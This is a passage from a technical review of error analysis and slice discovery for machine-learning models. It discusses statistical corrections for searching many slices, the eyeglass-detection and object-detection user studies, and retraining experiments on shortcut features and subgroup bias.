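Combining words makes the problem much worse, because 500 words form 124,750 possible pairs, and 5% of that is more than 6,200. The size limit removes most of these pairs. If two unrelated words each appear in a tenth of the documents, only 1% will contain both, well short of the required 5%. The limit also removes many single words, since most words are rare. iSEA must therefore test far fewer rules, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how many. Requiring an above-average error rate removes far fewer rules than the size limit does,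 because about half of all irrelevant words will meet that requirement by chance.

The forest also makes irrelevant words more likely to pass the test, because it chooses words that go with errors in the same documents the program then tests them on. Suppose the forest starts with 10,000 words, all irrelevant. About 500 of them will have p-values below 0.05 by chance. If the forest kept exactly those, all 500 would pass, instead of the 25 or so expected if it had picked 500 words at random. A real forest won't select them that precisely, but it will still tend to let more irrelevant words through. Any correction has to allow for the words the forest discarded as well as those it kept.

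*iSEA* describes no correction for any of this and no held-out data for confirming a rule. A p-value of 0.03 in its list is much weaker evidence than it would be for a single rule that someone had written down beforehand.

Yuan and colleagues also word their null hypothesis, the claim that a test tries to reject, the wrong way round. Their null hypothesis is that the slice has a higher error rate than the whole dataset, so a small p-value, taken literally, would be evidence that the slice's error rate is not higher. This is probably a slip, because elsewhere they treat small p-values as evidence of a difference. Chung and colleagues correctly use the null hypothesis that the model does no worse on the slice than on the other examples. Comparing the slice with the other examples also avoids the problem in the BiDAF study, where one group contained the other.

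### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

A search also overstates the error rates of the words it ranks highest. If a model gets exactly 20% of every kind of document wrong, and 100 irrelevant words each appear in 100 documents, the words' error rates will scatter around 20% by chance, and the highest will typically be about 30%. Anyone who sorts the words by error rate will see a ten-point gap that is only due to chance. On new documents containing the top word, the error rate would fall back to about 20%.

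The bootstrap does not correct this, because it resamples the documents in the winning slice without repeating the search that picked it. It would give the slice an interval of about 21% to 39%, which excludes the true rate.

Real weaknesses also look larger than they are, because the slice at the top of a list is usually there partly by luck. This may partly explain why the 36-point difference that Repantis and colleagues found on their discovery set shrank to 5 points on the holdout set.

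The problem is smaller for large slices. If each word appeared in 500 documents, the highest error rate would be only about 24% or 25%. iSEA's 5% limit is therefore useful, at least when the test set is big. Chung and colleagues give the same warning about searching for the worst slices. In their own experiments without the significance test, one version of their search returned slices of only five and seven people from a dataset of 30,000.

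### Three ways to correct for a search

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 500 tests, a rule needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 500 = 0.0001. This keeps the chance of any false discovery at 5% or less, but it also rejects many rules that describe real differences in error rate. If a model gets 25% wrong on a slice of 500 documents and 20% elsewhere, the p-value is about 0.003, which would be convincing for a single test but is far above the corrected threshold.

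Someone looking for ideas to follow up may be willing to accept a few false ones, so it makes more sense to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among everything reported. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which 10 of 100 hypotheses are true and the test detects 80% of the true ones. At a 5% threshold, the analyst finds about 8 real patterns and 4 or 5 false ones, so more than a third of the findings are wrong.

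The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own limit, which is its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It then accepts the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with all the smaller ones. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.04, and five above 0.05. The limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and so on up to 0.05. The procedure accepts the first four, where Bonferroni would accept only the first and an uncorrected test would accept five.

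This method needs all the p-values at once. iSEA could meet that requirement for the rules it proposes, because its code computes them before the user opens the interface. The requirement is a problem for rules that users invent as they go along, because nobody knows how many there will be.

Alpha-investing is for that situation. The analyst starts with a small error budget, often 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, and puts part of it at risk on each test by choosing a threshold. If the p-value is below the threshold, the analyst reports a discovery and the budget grows by up to 0.05. If not, the budget shrinks by slightly more than the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 each time, two tests without a discovery reduce the budget from 0.0475 to 0.0273, and a discovery can then raise it to 0.0773. Later tests never change earlier results. The method controls a quantity closely related to the false discovery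 rate, namely the expected number of false discoveries divided by the sum of the expected number of all discoveries and a small constant.

### Who decides the order of the tests

Alpha-investing works best when the most promising hypotheses come first, and the two groups who applied it to data exploration handled this differently. Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder, which searches tables such as census records for slices where a model does badly. The program decides the order, starting with rules that have one condition and testing larger slices before smaller ones. It stakes its whole budget on each test, so a single failed test uses it all up. This makes sense only if nearly all the early slices are real.

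Slice Finder also doesn't count every slice it examines as a test. It first sets aside slices where the difference is below a chosen size, then runs significance tests only on the rest. Because those slices were selected for a large difference on the same data, their p-values are too small on average. This hardly matters for a slice of 14,000 people, but it could for one of 30.

Zhao and colleagues built a system in which a person explores data through charts and decides what to look at next. They treat every filtered chart as a test unless the user objects, reasoning that people draw conclusions from charts without announcing them. Most of their rules spread the budget out because the user's first ideas may well be wrong. One rule deducts a fixed amount, such as a tenth of the starting budget, for each failure. Another risks less of the budget when the filter leaves little data.

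In simulations, these rules kept the rate of false discoveries at about 5% or below. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on 115 hypotheses from real users exploring census data. They applied the rules to only part of the data and checked the outcomes against results from the full dataset. The more cautious rules stayed below 5%, while some of the less cautious ones went as high as 9%. Zhao and colleagues warn that the full-dataset results were an imperfect standard and favoured the cautious rules.

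If the budget runs out, the user is supposed to stop exploring, which Zhao and colleagues admit is hard to explain. Users may also pick out the most important discoveries to act on, but their guarantee holds only if they choose without regard to the p-values. Teams could easily break this condition.

They are less enthusiastic about simply holding back half the data. Testing 25 false hypotheses at the 5% level, with no split or other correction, gives a 72% chance of at least one false discovery. Requiring each hypothesis to pass the test on both halves removes most of that risk but still leaves a 6% chance, and in their example it lowers the chance of detecting a real effect from 99% to 76%.

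Splitting the data in half would suit iSEA particularly well. The program could search one half without restriction, and the user could test the 20 most interesting rules on the other half with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The threshold would not need to account for the thousands of words discarded in the search, and the search would not exaggerate the new error rates.

### Newer tools for editing rules

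Other researchers have since built tools for editing rules. *Tempo* (2025) lets users edit and evaluate rules for subgroups while they decide what a predictive model should predict. In a study for *Editable XAI* (2026), 14 participants edited rules that they could understand and agree with, while trying to make them more accurate. Those rules describe how to make a decision rather than where a model fails, but the statistical risk is similar because repeatedly editing a rule until its score improves is also a form of search.

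The closest successor to iSEA, *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025), is for tables of data. A table of 100 features with two values each allows more than 1.3 million rules of up to three conditions, so the program examines a sample of them. Users can switch off any condition in a rule to see what it contributes. In a collection of prompts to language models, for example, one rule required both words related to law enforcement and words such as "law". Both of the responses on record were unsafe for 84% of the matching prompts. The figure was 80% with the enforcement words alone and 52% with the "law" words alone, so requiring the "law" words as well added little.

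Sivaraman and colleagues also split the data. The program searches one part, and the user sees error rates from the other, which removes most of the exaggeration at first. But when users re-rank the rules by those error rates, the top rule again owes its place partly to luck. The tool doesn't correct for this, and Sivaraman and colleagues warn that testing too many subgroups can produce false positives.

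They watched 13 data scientists use it for about an hour each on a survey of airline passengers. Several had expected flight delays to be a main source of dissatisfaction and were surprised that the proposed rules rarely mentioned them. To check, one wrote a rule for long delays and compared it with the proposed ones. Five wondered whether some of the patterns were due to chance or to features that occur together. Splitting the data helps identify patterns due to chance, but features that occur together will do so in both halves.

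## Eyeglass detection: testing on new photographs, then retraining

Errudite and iSEA work on text, where a rule can match words. But a developer who suspects that a model fails on photographs of "people in clear glasses" usually has no simple rule for finding them all. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) built a tool called Deblinder for this situation. They also retrained their model to see whether acting on such suspicions improved it.

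The model detects whether the person in a headshot is wearing glasses. It was trained on CelebA, a collection of more than 160,000 labelled photographs of celebrities, and was right over 99% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues imagine an airport using it at passport control, where travellers must take off their glasses for the photograph.

### Reports from ordinary users

A failure report is a short description, written by a user, of how or why a model failed on one input. At the airport, travellers could write one whenever the machine made an error. For the study, paid crowdworkers wrote 163 reports. Each worker saw three photographs that the model had misclassified and suggested a reason for each error, such as the glasses being rimless and reflective. Deblinder extracts common phrases from the reports and places similar phrases close together on a map. A developer who sees "thin", "transparent"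 and "rims" side by side may suspect that clear or thin frames cause errors.

Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons why such reports are not proof. First, as with the bank's question marks, the reports cover only errors, so the model may do just as well on clear frames as on dark ones. Second, the stated reason is a guess. Perhaps the people in clear glasses also wore them low on the face, and the position caused the errors.

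Reports of *how* a model failed are easier to check. Cabrera and colleagues collected 55 of these for a model that captions photographs of animals. Frisbees came up often because the model describes many standing dogs as holding one, whether or not they are, and anyone can check a caption against its photograph.

### Two tests and a percentage bar

In Deblinder's first test, the developer searches the photo site Flickr for new pictures that fit the hypothesis, runs the model on them and marks each answer right or wrong. This brings in successes as well as errors, and it can find kinds of photograph that the original data lacked. The second test is counterfactual, like Errudite's rewrite rules for text. The developer might darken a pair of clear frames in an image editor and see whether the model now detects the glasses. A bar shows the percentage of new photographs the model got right in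 the first test, or the percentage of edits that changed its answer as expected in the second.

Suppose the model is right on 8 of 10 new photographs of people in clear glasses. The drop from 99% may not be due to the clear glasses, because the 99% is for celebrity photographs, most of them of people without glasses. The model may do worse on Flickr photographs in general, or on glasses of any kind. A fairer comparison would be with Flickr photographs of people in dark-rimmed glasses. Ten photographs also give only a rough estimate of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%.

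The way the developer finds the photographs also affects the measured accuracy. Johnson and colleagues searched for test images with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Their object detector found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 pictures that best matched "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli pictures. They suspect that CLIP gives higher scores to pictures in which the object is in plain view. For skis, the detector did worse on the best matches (62%) than on all the pictures (74%). In a small check of five hypotheses, the detector was right on 47% of the matching pictures from one search method and 30% of those from another. This 17-point difference, due to the search method alone, was almost as large as the 20-point gap they required to count a hypothesis as correct. They therefore compared each group with other pictures found in the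 same way.

The editing test needs a comparison as well. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, built a system that suggests causes for an image classifier's mistakes and tests them by editing the images. The system first compared each edit's effect with that of irrelevant changes, such as flipping or cropping the image. By this standard, it also confirmed 10 of 30 sham causes, for which the edit might only replace one background with another of the same type. It confirmed none of them when Alavi used sham edits as the comparison instead, but Alavi chose this comparison after seeing the problem. For clear glasses, a sham edit could repaint the frames in another pale colour.

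### What ten practitioners suspected

Eight doctoral students and two software developers, all with at least three years' experience in machine learning, tried Deblinder on the 163 reports. Each had up to an hour and came up with two or three hypotheses, which Cabrera and colleagues grouped as follows.

| Suspected cause | Participants |
|---|---|
| Thin or clear rims, or none | 7 |
| Dark or tinted lenses | 5 |
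| Something covering the eyes | 4 |
| Poor image quality | 2 |
| Person looking sideways | 2 |
| Eyebrows mistaken for frames | 1 |
| Shadow over the eyes | 1 |
| Oddly positioned glasses | 1 |

Cabrera and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that Deblinder helps people find the most common patterns in the reports. It probably does, but all ten people read the same reports, so their agreement is weak evidence about the model. One of the ten did not realise at first that the reports covered only errors.

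The participants then tried one of the two tests, using extra images from the researchers. Cabrera and colleagues do not report how the model did on these images or how many of the hypotheses turned out to be wrong.

Three participants were unsure how specific to make their hypotheses. One hesitated between "face is obstructed" and "hair is covering their face". A broad description may hide the weakness by including many photographs that the model handles well, while a narrow one leaves few photographs to test and may miss related failures. Another participant started with a general hypothesis and narrowed it if the test did not support it. A revised hypothesis then needs to be tested on new photographs.

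### Retraining with a control

Cabrera and colleagues then collected photographs of the suspected kinds from Google Images and retrained the model. They compared three sets of extra training images, each added to the same random selection from CelebA.

| Condition | Extra images |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 more random images from CelebA |
| Control | 644 images from the web: 354 of people with glasses, 290 of people without |
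| Suspected slices | 673 images from the web: 361 of people with glasses that were clear or on a partly covered face, 312 of people without glasses whose faces were partly covered |

They repeated this with CelebA selections of different sizes and measured F1 on the test set. For a classifier, F1 combines precision (the share of its "glasses" answers that are right) and recall (the share of people with glasses that it finds):

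F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is more useful than accuracy when few people wear glasses, because a model that always answers "no glasses" would have high accuracy but an F1 of zero.

The images from the suspected slices gave the best result at almost every training size. The benefit of extra images shrank as the training set grew, probably because about 600 images make little difference among 40,000 to 70,000.

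Retraining on the control images also beat the baseline consistently, though nobody had chosen them to fit a hypothesis. Only the improvement over the control is therefore evidence for the suspected causes. Cabrera and colleagues think web images helped because they varied more in quality and in the position of the face. Another possible reason is that over half of them showed glasses, which are rare in CelebA.

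*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) reports a similar experiment with a closer control. The random images came from the same validation data as the targeted ones and were equal in number. Training with the targeted images again gave better results than training with the random ones, especially on the group where the model was weakest.

Neither result confirms every hypothesis behind the chosen images. In the eyeglass experiment, the whole improvement could have come from the images of covered faces alone, or from those of clear glasses alone. No images targeted dark lenses, the second most common suspicion. The F1 score covers the whole test set, so it does not separately measure performance on clear frames. Separating the two causes would require training four versions of the model, with clear glasses, with covered faces, with both and with neither, and testing each version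 on new photographs of both kinds.

### Acting on the wrong cause

Even when a model really is bad at something, training it on more examples may not help, so that is a separate hypothesis to test. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the share that came from one group, from none to all of it. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source if this training included none of them. The groups that gained most were not consistently those that had been scarce in the earlier training data, or those on which the model had done worst.

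Chest X-ray models diagnosed some diseases better in men and others better in women, even after training on equal numbers of each. One plausible cause was that breast tissue leaves the lungs underexposed in the image. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* and concluded that the main causes were in the datasets, not in physiology.

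In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) found a better explanation than anatomy for why models performed differently on men and women when detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The usual treatment is a chest drain, and the models had learned to treat the drain as a sign of the disease. In one dataset, 49.5% of the men with a collapsed lung had a drain, against 42.8% of the women. In a second dataset, the model's performance differed significantly between the sexes on an ordinary test set (p < 0.001), but not on one where drains were equally common in both (p > 0.1). The non-significant result does not prove that the difference disappeared, and Olesen and colleagues did not rule out a contribution from other illnesses. Still, the evidence for drains is much stronger than for anatomy, and collecting more X-rays of women would not stop a model from relying on drains.

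Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, recreated this situation in four datasets. In their X-ray version, a pacemaker took the place of the drain. It was a misleading clue to the diagnosis for both sexes, but more strongly for one than the other. Across the four datasets, corrections based on the groups with the visible difference, such as the sexes, made the model worse than no correction in 10 of 16 experiments. With two of the methods, average accuracy on the worse-off group was 69.4% with these corrections and 70.5% with none. Corrections that took account of the misleading clue raised it to 77.9%.

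### Fixing one cause of several

A change can also improve a model's average performance but harm a particular group. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on intensive-care records. For one hospital, adding records from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always reduced it for patients in the category "Other". Adding only patients from the group they wanted to help did not reliably work either. Cabrera and colleagues suggest tracking whether each change makes a model worse elsewhere, which they could not detect from their own overall F1 score.

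Johnson and colleagues warn that acting on an incorrect hypothesis may harm other groups, and cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023). That study shows something more worrying, because its diagnoses were correct but incomplete. Li and colleagues trained models to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. They pasted each vehicle onto a background and put another object beside it. The background and the object each suited the type of vehicle in 95% of the training images, so a model could use either as a shortcut. They then tried to correct for one shortcut or both. One method gives more weight during training to the group of images the model is doing worst on. The table gives this method's accuracy on different kinds of image.

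| Corrected for | Same mix as in training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 82% | 86% | 28% |
| Background | 96% | 92% | 69% | 40% |
| Object | 96% | 64% | 95% | 41% |
| Both | 92% | 81% | 88% | 75% |

Correcting for the background alone lowered accuracy by 17 points on images where only the object was misleading. Correcting for the object alone lowered it by 18 points on images where only the background was misleading, and with another method, accuracy on those images fell to 33%. But when both clues were misleading, correcting for only one of them helped with all four methods that used such labels.

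Alavi explains this pattern with a simplified model in which the clues add up like votes. Suppose a bird's appearance has 3 votes, the background 3 and a watermark 4. If only the watermark is misleading, the right answer wins by 6 votes to 4. Once a correction makes the model ignore the background, the right answer loses by 3 to 4. The correction has removed a clue that happened to point the right way, without making the model rely more on the watermark. If the background and watermark are both misleading, the same correction reduces the right answer's deficit from 4 votes to 1.

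Alavi found the same pattern in bird photographs after retraining a model on copies with altered backgrounds, altered watermarks or both. Correcting for the background alone lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Correcting for both raised accuracy on the worst group to 98.2%. A partial fix can therefore be worthwhile, but a team needs to know which images the model classifies less accurately afterward and how common they are.

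Faulty edits can undo much of the benefit. When 5% of the altered images showed the wrong type of bird under the old label, the background correction left accuracy on the worst group at 63.4% instead of 93.4%. Alavi's full system suggests causes, tests them and retrains the model. On a standard set of bird photographs, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.1% to 93.5% when it could choose from exact, ready-made edits, but only to 80.0% with edits from an image generator. The generator rarely damaged the main object, but only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed the system's checks changed the type of background.

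## Object detection: 180 hypotheses from 60 groups of photographs

The eyeglass study did not show how often people's suspicions about a model are wrong. Johnson and colleagues investigated this with a different image model. They had 15 people write a total of 180 hypotheses about its errors, then tried to check each one against photographs that fitted it. They could check 136, of which 70 were correct.

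The experiment used a small network trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, to list the kinds of object in a photograph. It covered five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, it used only photographs that contained it, so every error was a failure to detect that object.

### How a program groups the photographs

The participants looked at groups of photographs that a program had put together using a technique called slice discovery. iSEA matches words, but this program has none to match, so it uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces for a photograph, and similar photographs have similar embeddings. The program looks for clusters of similar photographs on which the model often fails, and a person then works out what they have in common.

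Johnson and colleagues tested two such programs. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) takes its embeddings from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. It groups photographs with similar content, true labels and predictions, and ranks first the groups where predictions and labels differ most. PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), uses embeddings from the model under study. It reduces each embedding to two numbers, adds the model's confidence that the object is present, and clusters the results. It ranks clusters by error rate times number of errors, so a cluster with 40 errors in 100 photographs (0.4 × 40 = 16) ranks above one with 8 errors in 10 (0.8 × 8 = 6.4).

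Both programs had done fairly well in tests without users. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known weaknesses, for example by making one kind of image rare in training. Domino found the weakness in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Plumb and colleagues trained models on generated pictures of coloured shapes and deliberately mislabelled certain combinations, so they knew every weakness and could count both missed weaknesses and false discoveries. But these tests don't measure what a person will conclude from a group of photographs.

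### What the participants did

Each program supplied its top four groups for each object, or 20 per program. Another 20 groups were random samples of the model's errors, to imitate a developer who reads errors in no particular order. Three participants saw each of the 60 groups. Each participant saw 12 groups, four from each source, with a different object for each source. Participants did not know which source a group came from.

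The participants were all computer science students with some experience of machine learning. For each object, they first saw 40 random photographs and the model's overall accuracy. They then saw 20 photographs from each group, with the errors outlined in red. They described one kind of photograph on which the model did badly, selected the photographs that matched their description, and rated how hard the group was to describe. In a pilot study, people often combined two ideas, such as giraffes that were either in silhouette or with a striped animal, so the final instructions allowed only one.

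The instructions also told participants to cover as many of the 20 photographs as possible. A "hypothesis" in this study is therefore a participant's best single description of a group, and the participant may not have been confident it was true. The questionnaire asked how accurate the model would be on such photographs, but Johnson and colleagues do not report the answers. Comparing those answers with the measured accuracy would have shown how badly each group misled participants.

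### Checking the hypotheses

To check a hypothesis, Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to rank the photographs of that object by how well they matched the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that actually fitted it, without knowing which source had produced the hypothesis or whether the model had got each photograph right. They followed written criteria, which kept their decisions consistent. A photograph of "people feeding a giraffe", for example, had to show a person, and either the person or the giraffe had to be holding food.

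They then compared the model's accuracy on these photographs with its accuracy on the 100 photographs that best matched the object's name alone. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower on the first set. They dropped 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 matching photographs.

| Source of the group | Hypotheses correct | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted |
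|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| All | 51% | – |

Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant (p < 0.001). The order was the same at every threshold up to 50 points. PlaneSpot did significantly better than random errors at only one of the seven thresholds tested (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence after so many tests.

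Of these figures, the 35% is the closest to ordinary error analysis, but it may be too pessimistic because the participants had to write something. An analyst who finds nothing in common among 20 random errors can read more or give up. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

### Why a description can fit and still be wrong

Many earlier studies judged slice discovery by coherence, meaning how well one description fits the photographs in a group. Johnson and colleagues found that, in the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, coherence had almost no relationship to whether the hypothesis was correct. If most of the photographs in a group showed broccoli on pizza, for example, the model did not necessarily have trouble with broccoli on pizza. The correlation between the number of photographs that fitted a description and whether the hypothesis was correct was 0.06, and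 it was 0.08 when they used the size of the performance gap instead (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Where at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall.

With about 85 hypotheses, the data are also consistent with a true correlation of 0.25, so coherence may have some value, but it is a poor substitute for checking the hypotheses.

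An example from Plumb and colleagues shows why. Suppose a model recognises the zebra in 180 of 200 photographs of zebras with people. A program that looks for errors may return only the 20 failures, so the model's accuracy on that group is 0%. A participant who describes the group as "zebras with people" has described it correctly, but the model is right on 90% of all such photographs.

This is the same problem as in the example of the bank's question marks, except that a program now chooses the errors. The program makes the problem worse in one way, because participants rated its groups as significantly easier to describe than random errors, and a clear pattern is tempting to believe. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future programs return a more representative sample of each kind of photograph, including photographs the model got right.

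### Three people, one group

Slice discovery also assumes that everyone sees the same thing in a group. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

These figures depend on what counts as equivalent. Two annotators compared the descriptions in pairs, and Johnson and colleagues treated a pair as equivalent if either annotator did. At least one annotator judged 48 of the 120 pairs equivalent, but both did so for only 26. If the rule had required both annotators to agree, the measured agreement between participants would have been even lower.

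Different descriptions of a group can all be true. A model could do badly both on distant giraffes and on giraffes behind trees, and one group could contain both. But if only one person looks at each group, the data the team collects next will depend partly on who that person was. Johnson and colleagues see the differences as an opportunity for a team to discuss several candidate explanations for the same group. The team would still need to test them, because three people looking at the 20 zebra errors could all agree and be wrong.

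### How far to trust the 51%

The result depends heavily on how the researchers chose the photographs for checking. They repeated the analysis in two other ways. The first kept the same matching photographs but compared them with all photographs of the object. The second also changed the search to favour photographs that matched the full description better than they matched the object's name.

| Source of the group | Main method | Compared with all photographs | Changed search, compared with all photographs |
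|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All | 51% | 37% | 68% |

The second column is probably too low. As with the broccoli pictures, CLIP's top matches are often easier than average for the model, so comparing them with ordinary photographs can hide real weaknesses. The third column may be too high, because the changed search tends to return unusually difficult photographs. The true figure could be anywhere between 37% and 68%. All three methods rank Domino first and random errors last, so that ranking is much more reliable than the percentages.

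The 44 dropped hypotheses add more uncertainty. If all of them were wrong, 39% of the 180 would be correct, and if all of them were right, 63% would be. The reported percentages imply that the random groups lost 9 of their 60 hypotheses, Domino's groups lost 16 and PlaneSpot's lost 19. (The appendix lists slightly different counts, which add up to 138 remaining hypotheses instead of 136.) The two programs' groups probably lost more because they led people to describe rarer kinds of photograph, for which a developer would most need to collect new data.

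Small samples also make individual verdicts unreliable. If the model is right 70% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 12 points with 15 photographs and about 7 points with 40. The next table gives the chance that a hypothesis would pass the 20-point test, assuming the comparison accuracy is exactly 70%.

| True gap | Passes with 15 photographs | Passes with 40 photographs |
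|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | under 1% |
| 10 points | 21% | 13% |
| 20 points | 50% | 56% |
| 30 points | 79% | 93% |

False hypotheses rarely pass, but a hypothesis near the threshold has a roughly even chance of passing. Some of the 66 "incorrect" hypotheses must describe real weaknesses. Chance is one reason, and another is that a true gap of 15 points counts as incorrect here, although a team might reasonably want to fix it.

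The hypotheses were not independent, because three people described each group. If all three wrote "broccoli on pizza", they were all right or all wrong. The significance tests treat every hypothesis as a separate observation, which overstates the evidence. Domino's 38-point advantage over random errors would still be about 2.6 standard errors if each group counted only once.

More seriously, the researchers may have checked hypotheses on the same photographs that had suggested them. They describe the photographs used for checking as new, but took them from the same test set as the groups, and they don't mention removing photographs that participants had already seen, either in the paper or its appendices. Any overlap would have made the hypotheses look more accurate than they were. For example, if the model got 80% of 30 new photographs right, adding 10 errors from the original group would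 lower its accuracy to 60%, low enough for a false hypothesis to pass if the comparison accuracy was 80%. The overlap is probably small where hundreds of photographs fit a description, but it could be large where only 15 to 40 do.

Removing the photographs that people had seen would create the opposite problem. In the zebra example, it would remove all 20 errors, and the model would appear perfect on the remaining 180. Searching one half of the photographs and checking on the other half, as suggested for iSEA, would avoid both problems. Johnson and colleagues had kept three-quarters of their COCO data for testing, so they probably had enough photographs to do this for most descriptions.

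It is also unclear how far the result generalizes. The participants were students looking at familiar objects, and Johnson and colleagues note that experts in their data, such as doctors, may interpret groups differently. Doctors might form better hypotheses about X-rays than students do about skis, but they would still be looking at groups chosen for the model's errors on them.

### Showing people the exceptions

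Several participants wanted to see more than 20 photographs. One wanted to retrieve others from the dataset to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Johnson and colleagues propose that tools should let users retrieve more photographs immediately and show them counter-examples. For "zebras with people", a tool would fetch some of the 180 photographs that the model got right, and the user would probably drop the idea within a minute.

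The tool would also need to report how common the exceptions are. A user who saw only successes could wrongly reject a true hypothesis, since a model that misses half of the zebras that appear with people still detects the other half.

*VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) comes closest to testing this proposal. It studies biases in CLIP, such as which photographs of people CLIP associates more strongly with the words "a photo of a CEO". Users of its tool collect pictures that share a feature, such as glasses, and can then ask for similar-looking pictures on which CLIP behaves in the opposite way. The researchers call these clusters "counterfactual", but they contain other existing photographs, not edited versions of the originals.

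Slyman and colleagues randomly assigned 22 participants to use either VLSlice or a plain sorted list of pictures. Many participants who used the list collected pictures of men in suits and labelled them "formal wear". One VLSlice user made the same collection, but he realised after looking at the counter-examples that it contained only men, and he began a separate group for women's formal clothes. VLSlice users collected about 85 more pictures per task than list users, and their groups were significantly more coherent.

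These improvements are useful, but size and coherence do not establish that a hypothesis is true. VLSlice users were more convinced that they had found systematic bias, with an average rating of 6.3 out of 7 compared with 5.0 for users of the list. Nobody checked whether the biases that participants reported held for other pictures, so the study doesn't show whether this greater confidence was justified. VLSlice also differs from the list in several other ways, including its clusters and a chart for checking trends, so the benefit may not have come from the counter-examples.

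### Letting software check the hypothesis

Newer methods check hypotheses automatically. In *GH-ESD*, the method mentioned earlier that looks for errors that increase with the strength of a feature, a language model proposes hypotheses, some from a description of the task alone and others from captions of sample photographs. A second model, which can read both pictures and text, then judges whether each object fits a hypothesis. The probability it gives to "yes" as opposed to "no" is the object's score, from 0 to 1. The method scores objects that the model under test got right as well as those it got wrong, so a group like the 20 zebras should not pass merely because its members were errors.

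Among objects that score above 0.5, the method measures how steeply errors rise within successive ranges of scores. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest rise is large enough. In the published examples, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", for which errors showed no consistent trend. The test was inconclusive for cars hidden by trees because there were too few of them.

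Choosing the steepest of many short stretches makes it more likely that a rise will appear by chance. A second version of the test instead requires a strong and statistically significant correlation between score and error. It did about equally well, and its results remained stable after a correction for multiple comparisons, so it seems the safer choice.

*GH-ESD* reports 102 slices from a test on detection errors, and a language model judged that 74% of them matched a known weakness. This figure is not comparable to Domino's 73%, because it measures something different and comes from an easier test. Three researchers had defined the known weaknesses after studying errors from several models. The benchmark's creators then replaced every prediction outside those weaknesses with the correct answer. A false hypothesis therefore covers mostly correct predictions, which makes it easier to reject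 than in real data, where errors are scattered everywhere.

For each known weakness, the benchmark measures what fraction of a slice's ten best matches belong to it. Hypotheses written from the task description alone, without any photographs, scored 0.62 on average, compared with 0.73 for the full set. Many weaknesses are apparently easy to guess, perhaps because half-hidden or unusual objects are hard for most models. As a control, Johnson and colleagues could also have had students write hypotheses after seeing only the 40 random photographs, to measure how much seeing the errors helped.

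*GH-ESD* also describes an attempt to fix a detector that often missed bicycles partly hidden by a person. Extra training that emphasised such photographs raised its precision score for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, whereas ordinary extra training raised it only to 28.6. But the emphasised training also used five times the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and this difference could explain some or all of the improvement. The researchers also built an interactive version of their tool, but they report no study of whether it helps people form correct hypotheses.

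*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes inside the model. The method requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts whether named features such as "medium size" or "lake" are present and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. Researchers can run a counterfactual test by switching one feature on or off inside the model and seeing how the answer changes, which avoids the side effects of editing a photograph.

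The method uses such switches to find the features that most affect the model's answers on misclassified images. It clusters the images by these features, then labels each cluster with the features that most affect whether an image belongs to it. The labels therefore describe what defines each cluster, which may differ from what caused the errors. A more direct test would be to correct the feature and see whether the model then answers correctly.

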